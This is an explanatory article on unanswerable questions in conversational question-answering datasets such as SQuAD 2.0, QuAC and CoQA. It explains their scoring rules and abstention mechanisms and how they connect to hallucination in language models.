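# Unanswerable questions in conversational question answering, and their link to hallucination in language models

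## What makes a question unanswerable, and what counts as hallucination

In conversational question answering, a system answers a series of questions about a text, called the passage, and later questions depend on earlier questions and answers. The system's answers are supposed to come from the passage. Researchers call a question unanswerable if the passage does not contain its answer, even if another source does. The system should then report that the answer is not in the passage, but systems have often given a specific answer anyway. This failure is closely related to hallucination, in which a large language model states as fact something that is false or that the supplied text does not support.

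### An example

The following passage is invented.

> Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871. Its first keeper, Ada Marsh, tended the lamp for the first nineteen years. A storm closed the tower in 1934, and in 1962 the county opened a museum in the keeper's cottage.

A user asks when the lighthouse opened, and the system replies "1871". The user asks who the first keeper was, and the system replies "Ada Marsh". Then the user asks, "How old was she when she left?" The word "she" can be understood only from the previous answer, and the passage contains nothing about Marsh's age.

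"She was 58" would be a fabricated answer, specific and fluent but unsupported by the passage. "I don't know" would be correct but gives no explanation, so the user can't tell whether the passage omits her age or the system missed it. A more helpful reply would be "The text doesn't give her age. She tended the lamp from 1871 to about 1890, so her year of birth would settle it." *Abstain-R1* (2026) presents a model trained to abstain, scores both its abstentions and the explanations that follow, and reports that neither skill comes automatically with larger models or standard training.

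The survey *Conversational Question Answering* (Zaib, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines unanswerable questions as those whose answers a system can neither find in the source text nor deduce from it. Unlike the question about Marsh's age, "When did she leave?" is answerable by this definition. The year, 1890, does not appear in the passage, but it follows from two numbers that do. Many systems of the late 2010s still could not have answered the question, because they replied only with an answer span, a continuous stretch of the passage such as "1871" or "Ada Marsh".

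Answer spans became the standard format with the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), built from Wikipedia paragraphs and questions written by paid online workers. Spans are easy to score, usually with F1, which measures the overlap in words between the system's answer and a human one. *SQuAD* mentions two human answers that differ only in length, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer one is the reference and a system gives the shorter, the system's answer contains two of the reference's four words, because the scoring ignores articles and punctuation.

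- Precision, the share of the system's words that occur in the reference, is 2/2 = 1.
- Recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the system's answer, is 2/4 = 0.5.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

Exact match, a stricter measure, gives this answer 0. When there are several human answers, the scorer keeps the best match. An unanswerable question has no reference words to overlap with, so the usual rule gives 1 for abstaining and 0 for any other response.

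### Five types of unanswerable question

In *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, Yatskar (2018) examined questions on 50 random passages from each of three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, the successor to Stanford's SQuAD; QuAC, where the questioner cannot see the text; and CoQA, where almost every question has an answer. Yatskar sorted the unanswerable questions into five types.

| Type | What is wrong | Yatskar's example | A question about the lighthouse |
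|---|---|---|---|
| Entity salad | The question strings together names from the passage, or made-up ones, into nonsense | Which "infinite hierarchy" implies that a problem is "NQ-complete" | Which storm did the cottage's lamp appoint? |
| False premise | The question asserts something that the passage contradicts | "When is the correlation positive?", where the passage has it strictly negative | Why did the tower stay open after the 1934 storm? |
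| Topic error | The question concerns something that the passage mentions but is not about | Earthquakes in California, for an article on Southern California | How many museums does the county run? |
| Missing information | The passage could easily have contained the answer but does not | The record high in January, for an article on temperature extremes | How old was Marsh when she left? |
| Content negation | The question asks for the opposite of what the passage states | Who did not cause the dissolution of the Holy Roman Empire | Who was not the first keeper? |

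"I don't know" is a poor reply to several of these questions. A user who believes that the tower stayed open needs a correction, and the nonsense question has no answer in any document. The questions with the topic error and the missing age probably have answers elsewhere, so a system could help by suggesting where to look.

### Text, model and world

The passage doesn't give Marsh's age. A parish register may record it, or no record may survive, in which case nobody knows it. The passage is identical in both cases, so a system with no other source can truthfully report only that the age is not in the passage. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for language models, separates the two cases by whether more text could make the question answerable. A question with "underspecified context" becomes answerable once the context supplies more detail,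 while an "answer unknown" question stays unanswerable regardless of context.

A model may also lack the ability to answer a question, as when a mathematics problem has a definite solution that the model cannot reach. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 3,500 questions for testing whether models can tell missing ability from missing information. For each question, a model must give an answer, say that the question lacks information, or say that the question exceeds its own ability. Nobody can label questions for the last option in advance, because it depends on which answerable questions a particular model gets wrong. The difference matters in practice because the model should ask the user when information is missing, but use a tool such as a search engine when it lacks the ability.

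The 18 models in the test could not reliably distinguish defective questions from questions beyond their own abilities. On knowledge questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 at recognising defective questions and 29 at recognising its own limits. (These are also F1 scores, but they are based on correctly classified questions instead of shared words.) On mathematics, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering solved slightly more problems than the plain version, 80.0% against 78.9%, but it scored 0 at recognising its own limits, while the plain version scored 84.8. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning may bias a model towards assuming that a solution exists, and that when it finds none, it judges the question defective.

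### False answers and unsupported answers

Suppose that Ada Marsh was born in 1832, and that the model was trained on a local history containing the date. "She was 58" is then true but still unsupported, because a reader with only the passage cannot check it. If she had been born in 1840, the same sentence would be both unsupported and false, and the reader could not tell the difference.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in machine-written summaries of news articles. One article covered a candidate's selection for the London mayoral election without naming the year, and a summary correctly added "2016". The paper calls such an addition a factual hallucination. It also distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which distort material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which bring in material from outside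 it. True additions were rare at the time, as more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were wrong.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) put the two standards into symbols in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. For a reference text R and a single claim c in an answer, R ⊨ c means that R gives enough evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c.

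- By the standard of support, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c.
- By the standard of truth, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific claim that is untrue.

Judging an answer by whether the reference supports it and judging it by whether it is true give the same result for most answers. The two standards differ when an answer adds something true that the reference does not contain, which is a hallucination only under the first standard. Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic graders with human labels on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, where the goal was to judge truth. Most of the language models used as graders agreed better with the humans when instructed to judge truth instead of support.

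True but unsupported answers may now be common because language models are trained on so much text. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. They made two altered versions of each puzzle, one with a random example deleted and one with the example deleted whose loss should do the most damage. They told three models to write "N/A" wherever the remaining examples were insufficient. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on 2, Gemini 3 Flash on 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30. Some of the deletions were harmless, so answering was often legitimate. But in a separate test with the answer key supplied, Gemini itself judged some deletions to make the puzzle unsolvable. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well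 after such a deletion as on the original, although a puzzle's score also includes questions that the deletion did not affect. The models may have remembered published solutions or inferred the lost words from related forms, and Majmudar and Filatova leave the explanation open.

Researchers use the term "hallucination" in different ways. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the terms "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination", and the second includes output that conflicts with the user's instructions or with the model's own earlier text. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They argue for that definition, under which "I don't know" is never a hallucination, even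 if a grader marks it as wrong. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

For questions about a supplied passage, support from the passage is the more natural standard. A customer who asks about a shop's returns policy wants the policy in the document, not last year's version from the model's memory, even if that version was once accurate. Maynez and colleagues were more permissive about summaries, accepting true additions that improve them. A reply can meet both standards by marking its sources, as in "The text does not give Marsh's age, but according to a local history she was 58."

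### Abstention, refusal and clarifying questions

Abstention means withholding an answer because information or evidence is lacking. Refusal means declining a request because fulfilling it would be wrong or harmful, as when a user asks how to break into the lighthouse museum at night. The two can sound alike ("I can't help with that"), and some writers use one word for both. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), describes a system that rates how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response accord with human values. The system abstains if any rating is zero, so it treats a dangerous request and a missing birth date the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues keep abstention and refusal separate, and leave out refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. The distinction matters for measurement because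 a model can get much better at declining dangerous requests without getting any better at detecting that a passage lacks a date.

A question can also be underspecified. If the user asks "When did it open?" after the conversation has mentioned both the tower and the museum, the passage supports two answers, 1871 and 1962, and the system should ask which building the user means. Kirichenko and colleagues describe this as information missing from the question rather than from the context, and they count a request for clarification as one way of abstaining.

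Abstention can also be a mistake. A system over-abstains if it replies "I don't know" when the user asks who the first keeper was. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for replies between answering and abstaining, such as a statement that the model cannot answer, followed by a guess.

### SQuAD 2.0

Early question-answering systems had little opportunity to abstain. The first version of SQuAD had 107,785 questions, each answered by a span of its passage. A system trained on it learned to rank the possible spans and return the best one, so it always returned an answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) points out that such a system only needs to pick the span that seems most related to the question, and never has to check that the passage supports that answer.

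SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 unanswerable questions to the existing SQuAD questions. Online workers read a paragraph and its original questions, then wrote up to five new questions that could not be answered from the paragraph. Each new question had to concern people or things in the paragraph, because otherwise a system could spot it by the lack of shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the kind the question asked for. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, soon after, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" cannot be answered from this paragraph, but the name of the Act is a plausible wrong answer.

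Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three systems that estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained above a set threshold. The strongest, DocQA with ELMo, had scored an F1 of 85.8 out of 100 on the first SQuAD. Trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0, it scored 66.3. Humans scored 91.2 on the old test and 89.5 on the new one. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9 on the new test, because 48.9% of its questions were unanswerable. This average does not separate the system's losses from fabricated answers from its losses from over-abstention. The planted decoys did work, however. When the systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question from the development set, about half of their answers matched the decoy exactly. Humans who made the same mistake chose the decoy almost as often.

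Much of the difficulty of SQuAD 2.0 came from how carefully people wrote its unanswerable questions. The best system scored 67.6 on the development set, but 83.0 when unanswerable questions were generated automatically by pairing questions with the wrong paragraph, and 89.6 when they were generated by swapping names and numbers.

Specialised systems have since overtaken humans on SQuAD 2.0. On Stanford's official leaderboard, the top entry, from June 2021, has an F1 of 93.2, against 89.5 for humans. General-purpose chat models did much worse at first. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) cites an early test in which ChatGPT matched the reference answer exactly on only 18% of SQuAD 2.0 questions, largely because it answered the unanswerable ones. In the paper's own test on 10,000 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 85.2% and 86.7% without special training, and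 a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the task reached 94.2%.

Some of the remaining errors may be labelling errors. When the two untrained models answered questions labelled unanswerable, a separate model judged more than 90% of the answers to be well supported by the passage. Sekharan and colleagues do not treat this as proof of mislabelling, but the dataset's creators had found that 7 of 100 sampled "unanswerable" questions had answers. The questions are also somewhat artificial. Their writers could see the paragraph and were trying to mislead, and Yatskar remarks that some of the questions would hardly occur to anyone who did not already know the text well.

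## QuAC, where the questioner cannot see the text

Someone with a genuine question has usually not read the text, unlike the writers of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. Choi, He and colleagues (2018) recreated this situation in *QuAC* (Question Answering in Context) by hiding the text from the questioners. The dataset has 98,407 questions in 13,594 dialogues about sections of Wikipedia articles, mostly articles about people. Nobody told the questioners to write unanswerable questions, but 20.2% of their questions had no answer in the section.

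### How two workers produced a dialogue

Each dialogue paired two online workers, a "student" who asked and a "teacher" who answered.

1. The student saw the article's opening paragraph and the title of one section, such as "Origin & History" for the cartoon character Daffy Duck. The teacher also saw the full text of the section.
2. The student typed a question.
3. The teacher either selected an answer span or marked "no answer". A span could have at most 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks), so that the teacher could not give away the whole section at once.
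4. The teacher added a yes or no where the question called for one, and advised the student whether to follow up on the topic.
5. The student read the reply and asked the next question.

A dialogue ended after twelve answered questions, when either worker chose to stop, or when the student had asked more than two unanswerable questions. Dialogues averaged 7.2 questions.

Teachers could not write in their own words, so a teacher who marked "no answer" could not explain what was missing or offer the nearest fact, as the most helpful reply about the lighthouse keeper's age did. QuAC therefore tests whether a system abstains when it should, but not whether it can do so helpfully.

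### Daffy Duck and Gaelic Ireland

In the dialogue about Daffy Duck, the student asks about the character's origin, and the teacher selects words stating that he first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*. The student asks what he was like in that cartoon and then whether he was the star. The teacher answers no, with a span that describes him as barely more than an unnamed bit player. The student naturally asks next, "Who was the star?", and the teacher marks "no answer". The student then asks how the character changed, why he acquired a lisp and whether there is an "unofficial" story about it, and gets an answer each time.

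The cartoon's star was Porky Pig, as its title suggests. But a system that replied "Porky" would score 0, because answers in QuAC must be based on the section, not on outside knowledge.

The dialogue about the invasion of Gaelic Ireland goes less well. The student learns that the main force landed in 1169 and that Diarmait, for whom it fought, was king of Leinster. When the student asks where Leinster is, the teacher returns a span about its recapture, which at best implies that it is in Ireland. The teacher replies "no answer" to "Were invasions common?" The student then asks for anything else of interest, and the teacher offers a papal bull of 1155 that gave Henry II of England authority to invade. The student asks who led the invasion and whether England defeated the Irish armies. The section answers neither question, and the third "no answer" ends the dialogue. Choi and colleagues call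 the student's questions good ones, and most readers would ask them.

### Why a fifth of the questions have no answer

The student in a QuAC dialogue has read only a title and an introduction, so they can guess the section's topic but cannot tell which details it omits. *Attentive History Selection for Conversational Question Answering* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a QuAC dialogue about the singer Lorrie Morgan in which the teacher names an album and the student asks which songs are on it, but the section does not list them.

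In the sample of 73 unanswerable QuAC questions that Yatskar examined, 71.2% asked for missing information, compared with 16.1% in the SQuAD 2.0 sample. Another 16.4% of the QuAC questions were topic errors. None rested on a false premise or asked for the opposite of what the passage stated, although those two types made up more than a third of the SQuAD 2.0 sample. "The text doesn't give that" is therefore an adequate reply to a typical unanswerable question in QuAC, because there is no misunderstanding to correct.

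The share of unanswerable questions rises as a dialogue goes on. Choi and colleagues found that students begin with general questions, which often have several acceptable answers, and later ask specific ones. A question like "Who was the star?" needs one particular name, while many spans could answer "What was he like?" By Yatskar's count, the answers in a QuAC dialogue touched only 28.4% of the section's sentences, so the students were not simply exhausting the text.

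The pay and the stopping rule may also have affected the share. Workers earned about $0.33 per question on average, at a rate that rose as the dialogue got longer. A third "no answer" ended the dialogue and the earnings from it. Some teachers may therefore have chosen a loosely related span instead, although Choi and colleagues do not report this. The reply about Leinster looks like an example, but that teacher had not yet marked anything "no answer". A later check suggests that the habit was not widespread. Workers who answered the same questions without having to keep a dialogue going agreed with the original teachers about as well as with one another, to within one point of F1.

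The stopping rule has a more certain effect. It allows at most three unanswerable questions per dialogue, so the 20.2% figure partly reflects the task's design and may understate how often curious people ask for something the text lacks.

### Deciding what counts as "no answer"

Each training question has one answer, from the original teacher. For the development and test questions, Choi and colleagues collected four more answers from other workers, for a total of five. Some of these workers spammed the task by constantly marking "no answer", so the researchers kept "no answer" only if most of the five had chosen it, and in that case deleted any other answers. Otherwise, they deleted "no answer" and kept the spans.

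Suppose three of the five workers find no answer to "Who led the invasion?" and two select "Diarmait". Abstaining then scores 1 and "Diarmait" scores 0. If one of the three selects "Diarmait" instead, the scores reverse. The rule protects the labels from spam, but it also hides honest disagreement about whether a text answers a question. Some errors also remain, since Yatskar judged 6.8% of the sampled "unanswerable" questions to be answerable.

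Choi and colleagues also excluded from the main score any question on which human answers agreed poorly (a human F1 below 40 out of 100). This removed about 10% of the questions, and apparently nearly all of those were answerable. A program that always abstains scores 20.0 on the full test set, which is the percentage of unanswerable questions, and 22.5 on the filtered set.

### The "no answer" token

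The strongest system in the original paper was BiDAF++, an extended version of a neural network designed for SQuAD. For every word in the passage, it scores how likely the answer is to start there and how likely it is to end there. The original design always returned a span. Choi and colleagues let it abstain with a method from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), where a system had to look for facts in sentences that often did not contain them.

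The method adds one extra position that stands for "no answer". Write sᵢ for the start score of word i, eⱼ for the end score of word j, and s₀ and e₀ for the two scores of the extra position. The network converts the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum:

- P(span from i to j) = exp(sᵢ)/S × exp(eⱼ)/E
- P(no answer) = exp(s₀)/S × exp(e₀)/E

Here S and E are the sums of the exponentials over all start and end positions, including the extra one. The system abstains if "no answer" is more probable than the best span. Both probabilities have the same denominators, so these cancel, and the system abstains exactly when

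s₀ + e₀ > sᵢ + eⱼ

for the best span. Levy and colleagues set s₀ and e₀ to a single learned number b, so every candidate answer had to clear the same bar of 2b. In QuAC, the extra position is a token at the end of the passage. The network reads it like any other word, so its score can vary with the question.

The system fabricates an answer when a wrong span outscores the "no answer" token. For the question about how old Ada Marsh was when she left the lighthouse, the span "nineteen years" might have a start score of 3.1 and an end score of 2.9, while the token has 2.6 and 2.8. The span wins by 6.0 to 5.4, and the system gives the length of Marsh's service as her age. The span scores well because it is a length of time in a sentence about Marsh. Those cues usually accompany correct answers, and about four in five of the training questions had a correct span. The words of such an answer come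 from the passage, but the passage does not support them as an answer to that question, and no step in the calculation checks for that support.

In the Gaelic Ireland section, "Who led the invasion?" has at least two tempting candidate answers, Diarmait and Henry II. Levy and colleagues examined the effect of such candidates in a sample of 40 questions, each paired with a sentence that did not answer it. For example, they paired a question about whom John McCain married with a sentence about his choosing Sarah Palin as his running mate. Their system wrongly answered 2 of the 14 questions where the sentence contained a candidate of the right type, and 1 of the other 26. The sample is too small to be conclusive alone, but the plausible wrong answers planted in SQuAD 2.0 misled systems in the same way.

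| System | F1 on the QuAC test set |
|---|---|
| Always "no answer" | 22.5 |
| BiDAF++, current question only | 50.2 |
| BiDAF++, with the two previous questions and answers | 60.1 |
| Humans | 81.1 |

The better version of BiDAF++ did at least as well as an average human on 54.8% of the questions, but did so on every question in only 4.0% of the dialogues. Choi and colleagues also tested a crude program that ignored the question and guessed where the answer was from the position of the previous answer. It scored 31.5, or 42.6 when given which questions were unanswerable, so most of the task remains even with perfect knowledge of answerability. Later systems narrowed the gap to humans. An unofficial copy of QuAC's project page, *Question Answering in Context*, lists a best score of 76.3, from August 2022.

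### When the metric rewards abstention

QuAC gives full marks for a correct abstention, so to get the highest score, a system should sometimes abstain even if it has a candidate answer. Let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and let f be the average F1, from 0 to 1, that the system's answer would get if an answer exists.

- Abstaining earns 1 with probability u and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is u.
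- Answering earns 0 with probability u and f on average otherwise, so its expected score is (1 − u)f.

Abstaining is better when u > (1 − u)f. Collecting the terms in u gives u(1 + f) > f, and therefore

u > f / (1 + f).

For f = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. This value of f is realistic, since four later systems tested in *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) scored between 0.62 and 0.67 on the answerable questions. A system that answers less well should abstain more readily. With f = 0.2, the threshold drops to about 0.17, which is below the overall share of unanswerable questions, so a system with no other information about a question would score best by never answering.

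The threshold reaches 0.5 only for a system whose answers are perfect. Any other system gains by abstaining on some questions that probably have an answer, because a correct abstention earns a full point while a correct answer usually earns only part of one. QuAC's metric thus encourages a little over-abstention. But a fabricated answer scores 0, the same as abstaining on an answerable question, so the metric gives no extra penalty for fabrication. At f = 0.6, a system should still answer when there is a one-in-three chance that the passage contains no answer.

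BiDAF++ does not follow this rule exactly, because it compares "no answer" with the single best span rather than with all the spans together. Suppose it gives "no answer" a probability of 0.30 and divides the other 0.70 equally among ten overlapping spans, each a slightly different cut of the same sentence. Each span then has a probability of only 0.07, so the system abstains, although u is below 0.375 and any of the ten would have scored most of the marks. Such splits are plausible in QuAC, whose answers average about 15 tokens, against 3 in SQuAD, and have vaguer boundaries. They may partly explain why three of the systems that Li and colleagues tested abstained on 27% to 28% of the questions and were right on only 57% to 58% of those.

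### When a system must build on its own answers

These scores all depend on human answers that no deployed system receives. Before the fifth question of a dialogue, the test gives the system the human answers to the first four, whatever the system itself replied. Qu and colleagues define the task this way, with a conversation history made up of earlier questions and their correct answers. A system that named the wrong lighthouse keeper would be given the right name before it had to interpret "she" in a later question.

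Li and colleagues measured what happens without the correction. They used four systems:

- BERT, a general language model that here also reads the two previous turns.
- GraphFlow, which models the links between question, history and passage, and has a separate component for detecting unanswerable questions.
- HAM, the system of Qu and colleagues, which learns how much weight to give each earlier turn.
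- ExCorD, from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency*, whose training pairs each question with a rewritten version that makes sense without the conversation.

Li and colleagues had people hold 1,446 new conversations with the systems about 100 QuAC passages, again without seeing the text. The systems ranked differently than on the standard test, so the researchers also repeated that test with each system's own earlier answers in the conversation history. All figures in the table are percentages or F1 scores out of 100.

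| Results from Li and colleagues | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with correct earlier answers | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| F1 with the system's own earlier answers | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Unanswerable questions detected, with correct earlier answers | 68.1 | 59.3 | 68.4 | 72.5 |
| Unanswerable questions detected, with own earlier answers | 61.4 | 33.0 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
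| Unanswerable questions detected, live conversations | 95.2 | 72.5 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Abstentions that were correct, live conversations | 75.0 | 93.0 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Share of questions that were unanswerable, live conversations | 34.6 | 20.6 | 34.1 | 33.2 |

Every system's F1 fell once it had to rely on its own answers. GraphFlow's score for detecting unanswerable questions fell by almost half, while the other three systems' detection scores fell by between 2 and 7 points. Li and colleagues point to GraphFlow's use of a separate component for this, which is harder to calibrate than a "no answer" option that competes directly with the possible answer spans.

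Part of the decline could be an artefact, because the questions in the repeated test came from conversations with different earlier answers. In one, the student asks for the first song of the band Frenzal Rhomb, learns that it was "Punch in the Face", and asks "How did it fare?" If the system wrongly abstains on the first question, "it" refers to nothing. In 100 conversations with ExCorD, 23% of the questions became invalid in this or a similar way. Li and colleagues wrote a program to detect questions with broken references and insert the missing names. It detected 72% of the invalid questions, but no system's F1 changed by more than 1.5 points. Broken references therefore seem to explain little of the decline.

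In the live conversations, about a third of the questions to BERT, HAM and ExCorD were unanswerable, compared with a fifth in QuAC. Li and colleagues attribute this to the systems' mistakes, which made it hard to ask a sensible follow-up, and to the lack of a teacher's hints about which topics were worth pursuing. The live conversations were also longer than QuAC's, at about ten questions each, and had no rule that ended them after three unanswerable questions. But the conversations with GraphFlow were just as long, and only 20.6% of the questions put to it were unanswerable.

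GraphFlow abstained much less than the other systems. Li and colleagues suggest that a system that returns more text gives people more to ask about, whether or not the text is correct. But GraphFlow also answered more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions, while the others answered 5% to 7%. A quarter of BERT's abstentions, by contrast, were on questions that it could have answered. Three of the systems detected far more unanswerable questions in live conversations than in the standard test, probably because many of the live questions were easier. A detection rate measured on fixed dialogues is thus a poor guide to how a system will perform with users, since the system's replies affect which questions they ask next.

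The people in the live conversations were also unreliable judges of abstention. After each conversation, they saw the passage and marked the replies as right or wrong. They tended to mark abstentions as wrong without checking whether the passage contained an answer, and to accept any reply of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question. Li and colleagues therefore needed two more people per conversation to verify the judgements. Without such a check, user ratings would favour a system that fabricates answers over one that abstains correctly.

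One wrong answer can also cause another. *Realistic Conversational Question Answering with Answer Selection based on Calibrated Confidence* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a passage about the film composer Joe Hisaishi. A question asks what made "this" so successful, meaning the film *Laputa: Castle in the Sky*, but the system takes "this" to mean Hisaishi's big break. The next question asks what other output the studio released. Misled by its earlier error, the system answers with *Laputa*, the film already under discussion.

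Their remedy is to delete the system's earlier answers that had low confidence. With the language model RoBERTa, F1 on QuAC was 65.1 with correct earlier answers, 61.5 with the system's own, and 61.2 with none, so keeping the system's own answers added only 0.3 points. Deleting only the low-confidence ones raised the score to 62.5. The method fails when a correct answer has low confidence. After one such answer was deleted, the system responded to "What else did they do?" by repeating what it had just told the user.

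Chat models have the same weakness. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, each asked at the end of a conversation in which the model wrote all the earlier replies. These questions have answers and come without a passage, so the test measures false statements, not abstention. Most models gave fewer correct facts, and contradicted the reference answer more, than when they received the final question alone. The length of the conversation did not explain this, since a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did better with correct replies in place of its own than with no conversation at all. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o, errors planted in the previous turn harmed its answers most when they were related to the final question.

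A model can also create the misleading history by answering too early. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes an experiment in which users reveal a mathematics problem piece by piece, so it has no definite solution until the last piece arrives. Models often attempted a solution before then, and these early attempts interfered with their later answers. Removing the models' past replies recovered part of the lost performance. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that only some of a model's earlier replies affect the later outcome, which favours removing selected replies over deleting them all.

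## CoQA, where almost every question has an answer

QuAC's students asked unanswerable questions because they had not read the text. In *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), both workers in each conversation could read the passage, and only 1.3% of the questions had no answer in it. A system can therefore score well on CoQA without ever abstaining. Researchers still often use it to test hallucination detectors, programs that estimate whether a model's answer is wrong.

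### The collection

CoQA has about 127,000 questions in 8,400 conversations. Each conversation is about one passage of roughly 270 words, taken from a children's story, a novel, a school English exam, a news report, a Wikipedia article, a story posted on Reddit or a science text. Conversations average 15 questions, about twice as many as in QuAC.

One worker asked the questions and another answered them, and both saw the passage and the conversation so far. If the questioner typed a word that occurred in the passage, the interface displayed a prompt to rephrase the question. The answerer first highlighted a span of the passage as evidence, which Reddy and colleagues call the rationale. The interface copied this span into the answer box, and the answerer edited it into a natural reply. If the passage did not contain the answer, the answerer wrote "unknown" and highlighted nothing.

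In one passage, a woman named Jessica is expecting her granddaughter, her daughter and her daughter's husband on her 80th birthday. The questioner asks whether she planned to have visitors and then "How many?", and the answerer replies "Three". No span of the passage gives that number, so a QuAC teacher could only have selected the words that name the guests. CoQA's answers average 2.7 words, far fewer than QuAC's.

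Free text would also have let answerers explain what was missing, but CoQA, like QuAC, reduces every abstention to a bare label.

### Why readers seldom ask what a text omits

Someone who reads in a passage that a lighthouse opened in 1871 can easily ask when it opened. To ask how old its keeper was, they would have to notice that the passage doesn't give her age.

Instructions do not seem to explain the low figure, since the questioner's screen in CoQA listed "unknown answers" among the kinds of question to include. But questioners were also told to keep going until they had covered the full story, and they largely worked through the passage in order. Reddy and colleagues divided each passage into ten equal parts and found that early questions concerned the first few parts and later questions moved towards the end. In the 50 CoQA conversations that Yatskar examined, the answers touched 63.3%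 of the passage's sentences, more than twice the share in QuAC, and 72.0% of the questions asked for more detail on the current topic.

Kim and colleagues, who developed ExCorD, found another sign that CoQA's questioners were not looking for information. Questions such as "Anything else?" make up 11% of QuAC but only about 3% of CoQA, where the questioner can see the passage. In about 12% of CoQA's conversations, all in the training set, a single worker wrote both the questions and the answers because no partner had appeared within a minute.

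### Scores on the unanswerable questions

Reddy and colleagues tested five systems and broke down the development set results by answer type. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| System | How it replies | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq | Writes an answer word by word | 27.5 | 33.9 |
| PGNet | Does the same, but can copy words from the passage | 45.4 | 38.2 |
| DrQA | Selects a span or "unknown" | 54.7 | 55.0 |
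| Augmented DrQA | Selects a span, "yes", "no" or "unknown" | 67.3 | 49.1 |
| DrQA+PGNet | Selects evidence with DrQA and rewrites it with PGNet | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| Humans | | 89.9 | 72.3 |

The development set has about 8,000 questions. If 1.3% of them are unanswerable, the scores in the right-hand column are based on only about 100 questions. A score near 50 then has a standard error of about 5 points, so the differences between the last three systems may well be due to chance.

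DrQA's 55.0 is also less impressive than it looks. DrQA can only select words from the passage, so during training Reddy and colleagues replaced any answer containing other words with "unknown". This affected about 17% of the training questions, which must include many with the answer "yes" or "no". DrQA learned to use "unknown" both when the passage had no answer and when it had one that DrQA could not express. It scored only 7.9 on questions whose answer was "yes". The augmented version, which had separate options for "yes" and "no", scored 75.7 on the "yes" questions but 49.1 on unanswerable ones.

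Humans disagreed more about the unanswerable questions than about any other type. Reddy and colleagues collected three more answers to every development and test question. The new workers tried to guess the original answer and saw it after each attempt, which raised human agreement by 5.4 points of F1 in a pilot study. The researchers measured human performance by comparing each of the four answers with the other three. If three workers write "unknown" and one writes "nineteen", the three score 100 and the dissenter scores 0, for an average of 75. The human score on unanswerable questions was 72.3, slightly worse than if one worker in four had dissented on every question.

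CoQA's scoring is lenient towards such disagreements. The scorer makes four sets of three human answers, leaving out a different answer each time, then averages the system's best match in each set. If one worker wrote "unknown" and the other three wrote "nineteen", a system that answers "unknown" still scores 0.75 out of 1.

- A system that replies "unknown" finds a match in three of the four sets and scores 0.75.
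- A system that replies "nineteen" finds a match in all four and scores 1.

If the workers had split two to two, both replies would score 1. QuAC's majority rule discards the minority view when workers disagree, so the same reply can earn most of the marks on CoQA and none on QuAC.

### How little abstention counts towards the total

If A is a system's average F1 on answerable questions and U its average on unanswerable ones, its overall score on CoQA is

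0.987 × A + 0.013 × U.

Augmented DrQA's overall score is 0.987 × 67.3 + 0.013 × 49.1 ≈ 67.1. If it had never replied "unknown", its score on unanswerable questions, U, would have been roughly 0 and its overall score 66.4, a loss of 0.6 points after rounding. Even a perfect system would lose only 1.3 points by never abstaining. On SQuAD 2.0, where nearly half of the test questions are unanswerable, a perfect system that never abstained would lose about 49 points.

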